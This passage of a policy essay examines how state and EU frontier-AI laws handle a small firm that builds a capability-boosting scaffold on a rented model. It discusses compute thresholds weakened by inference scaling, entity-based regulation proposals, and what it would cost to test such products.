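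Under California's law, the firm isn't a frontier developer, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The model's developer deployed it by renting it to the firm, and had to publish a report at or before the model's release. The firm's scaffold doesn't trigger a new report, because the developer hasn't changed the model. Nobody has to assess the product unless the developer has promised in its framework to look for outside scaffolds.

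New York's law gives the same result. It allows penalties against "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without filing the required disclosure statement, but only large frontier developers have to file one, so the firm has nothing to file. Illinois has almost identical wording, and its auditor would examine the developer, not the firm.

If the product later caused a disaster that met the legal definition, the developer would have to report it. The firm wouldn't have to, but it could file a report as a member of the public. New York's law also leaves the developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, and the firm would be an obvious candidate.

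The table shows how the duty to assess the product changes in three variations.

| How the product is made | EU AI Act and Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| The firm adds a scaffold to a rented model | The developer, if it could foresee the scaffold or learns of its effect | Nobody, unless the developer's framework covers it |
| The developer sells the same scaffold itself | The developer, before release if the change materially undermines its earlier case | The developer, if it counts as a substantially modified model |
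| The firm uses an open-weight model below both compute lines | Nobody, unless the Commission designates the model | Nobody |

The last row describes a realistic case under the American laws. If ChinaTalk is right that no Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fall outside all three state laws despite their hacking ability. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

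### Why inference compute weakens a training threshold

Legislators use training compute because it is easy to count and a developer can estimate it before training begins. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training compute becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers gain more capability from inference. A model below the legal threshold could perform like one above it if someone used enough inference compute on each task.

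The compute-equivalent gain described earlier shows how large the gap could be. Let D be a model's training compute, K the legal threshold and g the gain from a scaffold or extra inference. The model performs as if its developer had used gD to train it, so it reaches the intended level without crossing the legal line when

K/g < D ≤ K.

If g is 5 and K is 10²⁶, every model trained with between 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations falls into this gap. Legislators could lower K to 2 × 10²⁵, but the law would cover many more models, most of them harmless. The EU already has a version of this problem. The chairs who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the final text, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

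Adding inference to the total wouldn't work well either. A popular model may use far more computation answering millions of questions about recipes and homework than an attacker needs for one exploit. The relevant quantity is how much computation someone can use on a single task, which the developer doesn't know when it finishes training.

Ord distinguishes this use of inference after release from inference during training, when a model reasons through many problems so that its developer can train it on the results. The state laws handle inference during training better, because they count reinforcement learning. He also points out that expensive inference could have a benefit, since fewer people could afford to use a dangerous capability at full strength, even with stolen or published weights. That benefit looks small in cybersecurity, given how little the attacks on AISI's hardened range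 cost.

A training compute threshold can still identify developers whose models deserve close attention, because inference compute helps most when the model is already strong, as AISI's tests showed. But falling below the threshold doesn't mean a model is safe, especially if anyone can download it and run it with a large budget.

### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed imposing duties on large companies that develop frontier AI, identified for example by how much they spend on AI research and development. Each company would have to manage the risks of all its frontier work, without a new dispute over whether each model had crossed a compute threshold.

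A company-wide duty could cover several of the cases described earlier: IM1 during testing, an o3-pro that keeps its predecessor's weights, and security failures that aren't specific to any one model. It would also spare a start-up that trains a specialised model with a lot of compute but has little else in common with OpenAI.

The state laws already base their fullest duties on the company's revenue as well as the model's training compute. But revenue is a poor test of danger. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on a powerful model before selling anything and still have only the lighter duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would apply to it.

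The six-person firm is a serious problem for their proposal. It spends so little on research that no sensible company threshold would cover it, yet its scaffold raises the model's capabilities to a dangerous level. Regulators could reach the firm indirectly by requiring the large developer to monitor its API for dangerous uses. This could work for a hosted model, but not if the firm switched to an open-weight one.

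A rule for systems would reach the firm directly, but it might also cover thousands of harmless products. Suppose small companies sell 10,000 products built on frontier models, five of which are dangerous, and each test costs $6,000, about what Mahajan accidentally spent on GPT-5.2 Pro. Testing them all would cost $60 million, or $12 million for each dangerous product found. Many firms selling recipe planners or contract-summarising tools would probably give up rather than pay.

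A narrower rule could apply only to products that are sold for finding or exploiting flaws, or that can act on other people's networks without supervision. If it covered 200 products, including all five dangerous ones, the tests would cost $1.2 million, or $240,000 per dangerous product. The large developer could share its own test results with these firms, so they would only have to measure what their scaffolds added.

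Even this rule would not cover a hobbyist who publishes a scaffold for free or a criminal group that keeps one to itself. It would also burden defenders, who buy the same tools to protect their own software. A regulator could reduce that burden by requiring only a test and a report from the firm. It would restrict sales only if the product was much more capable than what anyone could already build with public tools.
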